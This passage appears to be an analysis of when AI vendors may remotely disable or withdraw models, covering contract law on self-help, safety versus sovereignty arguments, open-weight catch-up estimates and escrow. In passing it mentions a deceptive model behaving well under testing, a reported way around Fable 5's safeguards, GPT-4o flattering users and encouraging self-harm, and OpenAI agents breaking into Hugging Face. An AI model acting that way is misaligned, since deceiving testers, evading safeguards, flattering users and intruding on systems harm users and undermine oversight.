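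Other cases depended largely on what the customer had agreed to. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement* (1991), a federal court in Minnesota ruled for a vendor that had remotely disabled the software of customers who had stopped paying, because their contracts allowed it. In *Werner, Zaroff v. Lewis* (1992), a New York court held a programmer liable for secretly setting a law firm's billing software to stop after a certain number of claims. The programmer's mistake was hiding the limit, which was of a kind found in many licences today.

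State law commissioners then tried to write a general rule in a model statute, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (1999). It allowed electronic self-help only if the customer had separately agreed to the term permitting it. The vendor had to give a person named by the customer 15 days' notice, describe the alleged breach and say whom to contact about it. The vendor could not disable the software if it had reason to know that this would seriously harm public health or safety.

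Many business customers thought even this was too generous to vendors, and in 2002 the commissioners amended the model statute to ban electronic self-help altogether. By then only Virginia and Maryland had adopted the statute, each with its own changes. Several other states passed laws to protect their residents from it.

The model statute treated expiry more leniently. Without giving 15 days' notice, a vendor could include code that stopped the software at the end of an agreed period or after an agreed number of uses. The distinction is reasonable because a customer that knows the end date can plan for it, whereas Revlon could not have planned for an overnight shutdown. It is also a reason to use licence expiry to withdraw models, as long as the vendor puts the date in the contract.

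### What a vendor needs before it disables a model

No general rule in the United States requires a vendor to get a court order before it disables a model on a customer's machine. The vendor mainly needs a contract that clearly allows this, and it must give whatever notice the contract requires. In Virginia or Maryland, it should check the state's statute first. If the contract doesn't mention remote disabling, it is safer to get the customer's consent or seek an injunction.

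A vendor that withdraws a model without permission may commit a crime. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly sending code or commands and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. An air gap doesn't remove this risk. In *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996), a federal court in California let a claim under the Act proceed over disabling code that had arrived on an update disk. A vendor could face a similar claim if it hid an expiry date in a model update that a customer carried across the air gap by hand.

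The contract should also name a serious flaw and a government order as separate grounds for disabling the model, since the customer may have done nothing wrong in either case. These grounds need a shorter notice period than the fifteen days that is fair for an unpaid invoice, because a flawed model could be giving lethal advice in the meantime.

European vendors can't assume that their duty to recall a faulty system lets them access a customer's server without permission. EU law also requires member states to criminalise serious interference with computer systems "without right", and Article 20 does not expressly give vendors a right to interfere. Here too, the vendor should get permission in the contract.

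Vendors need to take particular care with bankrupt companies and the US government. If a company is in bankruptcy, American law generally bars its suppliers from ending contracts or taking back property without the bankruptcy court's permission, so disabling the model could be unlawful even if the contract allowed it. A court can normally order a private company to stop using software it no longer has a licence for, and to destroy its copies. But if a federal agency kept running a vendor's software after its licence had ended, copyright law would let the vendor sue only for compensation, not for an order making the agency stop.

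## Whether the remaining power is worth keeping

A vendor that can withdraw a model from a customer's server can protect people from a dangerous flaw, but it can also leave a hospital without a tool it relies on. AI safety researchers mostly stress the protection, while advocates of digital sovereignty, who want countries and organisations to control the technology they depend on, stress the risk of being cut off. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to withdraw it, but also gives users a base that "providers can't change or deprecate".

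### The safety argument

The case for keeping withdrawal power runs as follows:

1. People often discover faults in a model, or ways to misuse it, only after its release.
2. If the developer can still reach the copies, it can correct or withdraw them.
3. A deployment that the developer can reach is therefore safer than open weights.

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect that some dangers will be discovered only after a model is in use. Some appear only when the model interacts with other systems, and others take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is deployed.

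Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had to disable in June 2026, suggests that extensive testing can miss ways around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, its staff, government testers and private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to get around them. Three days after the release, the US government already knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way. Anthropic considers the finding minor because the method produced only routine defensive security work, but the same testing could also miss a serious gap.

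Anthropic could also correct the problem. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers) that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, but the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. People now download that model more than 3 million times a month.

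Both corrections took place on servers the developers could control. The vendor could supply a better classifier for a customer's own server, but the customer's staff might leave it switched off if it blocked too much ordinary work.

Open weights also have a safety advantage, because outsiders can study them. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones. A proprietary model on an isolated server may be impossible for outsiders to examine or for its developer to fix. It is still safer than open weights in one important respect, because a criminal can't simply download it.

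### Isolated copies

The power to withdraw a model is weakest in isolated systems, such as the US military networks that run Claude, and these often do the most sensitive work. A supporter of the safety argument can reply that isolation prevents some harm, since a model that is good at hacking can't attack a bank from a network with no outside connection. But isolation doesn't stop a model from giving wrong advice to the people who use it.

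Expiry dates also help, though a withdrawn copy will keep working for at least as long as the longest outage the vendor has promised to tolerate. For isolated sites, the safety argument therefore mainly supports more testing before delivery and shorter licences, rather than a remote off switch, which wouldn't work there.

A law that requires an off switch can even encourage developers to release models that can't be switched off. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI safety, supports one such bill's requirement but objects that it exempts open models, which can't have an off switch. A developer could then avoid the requirement by publishing its model's weights, which is the least reversible thing it can do.

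### If an open model can do the same

Withdrawing a model to prevent misuse achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. These models included Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that has published the weights of many of its models. After Fable 5 was withdrawn, attackers could therefore still use other models to get almost everything the reported technique had offered.

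The same problem arises in biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model when the company tested it on practical knowledge that could be misused to cause biological harm.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who see AI as a "normal technology", make a broader version of this objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting access to AI gains a few months at most, because open models catch up. They would rather put the effort into resilience, such as finding security holes in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Unlike restrictions, which depend on a single chokepoint, these defences work whichever model an attacker uses.

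Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about government restrictions on releasing models and doesn't discuss copies on customers' servers, but its reasoning applies to them too. It is a good argument against relying on withdrawal alone, but a weaker one against keeping the power to withdraw models, since a few months can be useful. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

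Sometimes no open model is as capable as the closed one being withdrawn. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK institute and its American counterpart, tested Moonshot's newest model shortly before its planned open release. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average. Withdrawing one of those closed models would have taken away a capability that attackers couldn't get by downloading an open model.

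Withdrawing a model also tends to be less useful the older the model is. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer withdraws a leading model one month after release, attackers may have to wait another three to six months for an open equivalent. If the model is eight months old, they probably have one already. UK AISI warns, though, that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the sudden jump that two closed models made in April.

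The objection that people can switch to another faulty model is weak when the fault harms the model's own users. People who used GPT-4o didn't want a model that encouraged self-harm, and few would have looked for another that did when OpenAI removed it. A vendor that withdraws a medical model for recommending dangerous doses protects patients even if other bad models are available.

### When people depend on the model

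Suddenly removing a model can itself cause harm. After the June directive, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had abruptly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The disruption was real, but Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few hospitals could have rebuilt their work around it, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

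Losing a model that a hospital had used for two years would be much worse. Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, told The Decoder that a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage the European economy if companies could no longer run their processes without AI.

Partial restrictions can limit this harm, and O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to agree fallback options with customers in advance.

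The case for suddenly withdrawing a model to prevent misuse usually weakens as the model ages, because open models catch up and customers come to depend on it. The case is strongest for a new model with unusual abilities. Vendors should normally offer a replacement before withdrawing an older model, unless a fault in it is harming its users.

### The continuity argument

Advocates of digital sovereignty start from the customer's needs:

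1. Organisations need tools that keep working.
2. A vendor, or the government it answers to, may withdraw a model for its own reasons.
3. The organisation should therefore hold a copy that nobody else can stop.

Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure as essential as electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe can't keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight.

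Many companies evidently don't feel the need so strongly. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* gives examples of firms doing roughly the opposite of what the EU recommends. Thales, a French company, signed a partnership with Google Cloud in May. This may be sensible for each firm, which gets a better product and runs a small risk. But one order from Washington could cut off thousands of firms on the same day, so a government has more reason to worry than any single buyer does.

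Some withdrawals have had nothing to do with the customer's conduct or a faulty product. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. Besides issuing the June directive, Washington recently asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

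Such orders are still fairly rare, and the council itself thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software, is unlikely. The United States also has a reason to use this power sparingly. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that frequent use could encourage allies to depend less on American AI. But customers could not have known in June that access would return within three weeks.

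Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It complained that the directive's letter gave no details of the security concern. Customers could more easily accept a vendor's power to withdraw models under a transparent process like that, because they would know what might trigger a withdrawal and how to challenge it.

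Hosting a model in the customer's own building isn't enough to ensure continued access. The French AI and Digital Council warns that hosting American services on French soil wouldn't prevent a cut-off, though it might help in negotiations. Cornelißen makes the same point about Claude in AWS AI Factories. To ensure continued access, the customer needs either open weights or a licensed copy that never expires and works offline.

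Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the Centre for Future Generations argues that adopting them uncritically swaps one dependency for another. That is true of future versions, which a Chinese company could stop publishing, but less true of copies already downloaded, which neither the Chinese nor the US government can switch off. Buyers still have to check those copies for hidden faults.

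### Missed fixes

Anyone who holds a copy that nobody else can stop can't rely on anyone else to fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on open weights inherit the model's flaws. A customer that keeps a withdrawn proprietary model inherits its flaws too. The customer may be able to retrain the model itself, but it first has to learn that something is wrong.

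The software around the model also needs fixes, and delays are becoming more dangerous. Developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can use that code to find the flaw. In an October 2026 experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an open model, GLM 5.3, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A bank that kept an old model server online without updates could face similar attacks, though an air-gapped site would be much harder to reach.

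An organisation that wants an independent copy should therefore keep accepting corrections as long as the vendor offers them. It can test each one first and refuse those that make the model worse for its purposes. Accepting a correction still leaves it some independence, because it can go back to the old copy if it needs to.

### How quickly a retained copy loses value

Suppose a bank keeps a leading proprietary model after the vendor stops supplying it. The copy works as well as it did before, but newer models overtake it. Eventually the bank could download an open model that is just as good, and the old copy would no longer give it an advantage in general ability.

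The research group Epoch AI has estimated how long open models take to catch up with the leading model. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher.

Tests with public questions probably overstate the abilities of open models, whose developers may tune them more heavily for such tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a longer gap on those with private questions. Epoch AI has also looked at models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. The table lists these estimates alongside the two for hacking.

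| What the comparison covers | How far open models trail the leading ones |
|---|---|
| Overall ability, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
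| Models on one gaming card, August 2025 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 12 months |

If the bank's model was new when the vendor withdrew it, its lead over open models would last between four and ten months. If the model was already six months old, the lead would last four months at most and might already be gone. After a year, the bank could perhaps replace it with a small model that runs on a gaming card, though the replacement might do worse on real work than on tests.

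These figures measure general ability, which isn't the only thing the bank is paying for. If the bank has spent two years checking how one model handles its loan documents, switching to a new model means repeating much of that checking, even if the new one is better. A frozen copy can go on sorting the same documents for years. It loses value much faster when it is used against opponents who can get newer models. For example, a security team that defends its network with last year's model may face attackers using this year's.

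Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. She suggested that Europe should develop smaller models that need less electricity and smaller data centres. This seems right for sorting documents, but Kimi K3's results suggest that smaller models would be a riskier choice for defending a power grid.

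### Notice, frozen versions and escrow

Some compromises give customers continuity while leaving the vendor some power to withdraw a model. The simplest is a notice period. A vendor could promise a year's warning before retiring a model for commercial reasons, which would give customers time to test a replacement. The promise shouldn't apply when a model has a dangerous flaw, and it can't bind a government. The June directive reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company had to comply at once.

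A vendor can also promise to keep one version unchanged for a fixed time, perhaps two years. This suits a hospital that has to recheck its procedures whenever the model changes. The contract could let the vendor supply security fixes separately and give the hospital a short time to test each one before switching.

Escrow means leaving a copy with an independent third party, which hands it over only if agreed conditions are met. Companies have long used it for the source code of important software, usually in case the supplier goes bankrupt. For a language model, the customer might keep an encrypted copy of the weights while the escrow company holds the key. The customer would also need the right chips and people who could run the model, so it should rehearse the handover.

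The conditions for releasing the key would be hard to write. The key should clearly be released if the vendor goes bankrupt and withheld if the model has a dangerous flaw. But a vendor that wanted to force customers onto a more expensive model could describe the withdrawal as a safety measure. The contract should name an independent expert who can examine the evidence within a few days. If lives are at risk, the model should be switched off in the meantime.

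Escrow would probably fail against an American export control, the kind of order that worries sovereignty advocates most, because an American escrow company would have to obey it just as the vendor would. A European escrow company might avoid this problem, but sending the weights to Europe could require permission from the US government. Each extra copy of the weights also gives someone another chance to steal them, though storing the decryption key elsewhere reduces that risk.

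An organisation that mainly fears a foreign government would do better to keep an open model ready as a fallback. There are signs this can work in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A hospital could use its preferred proprietary model every day and keep an open one on its own server, perhaps several months behind but good enough to summarise letters. Its staff should try the open model on real work a few times a year to find out what it can't do before they have to rely on it.
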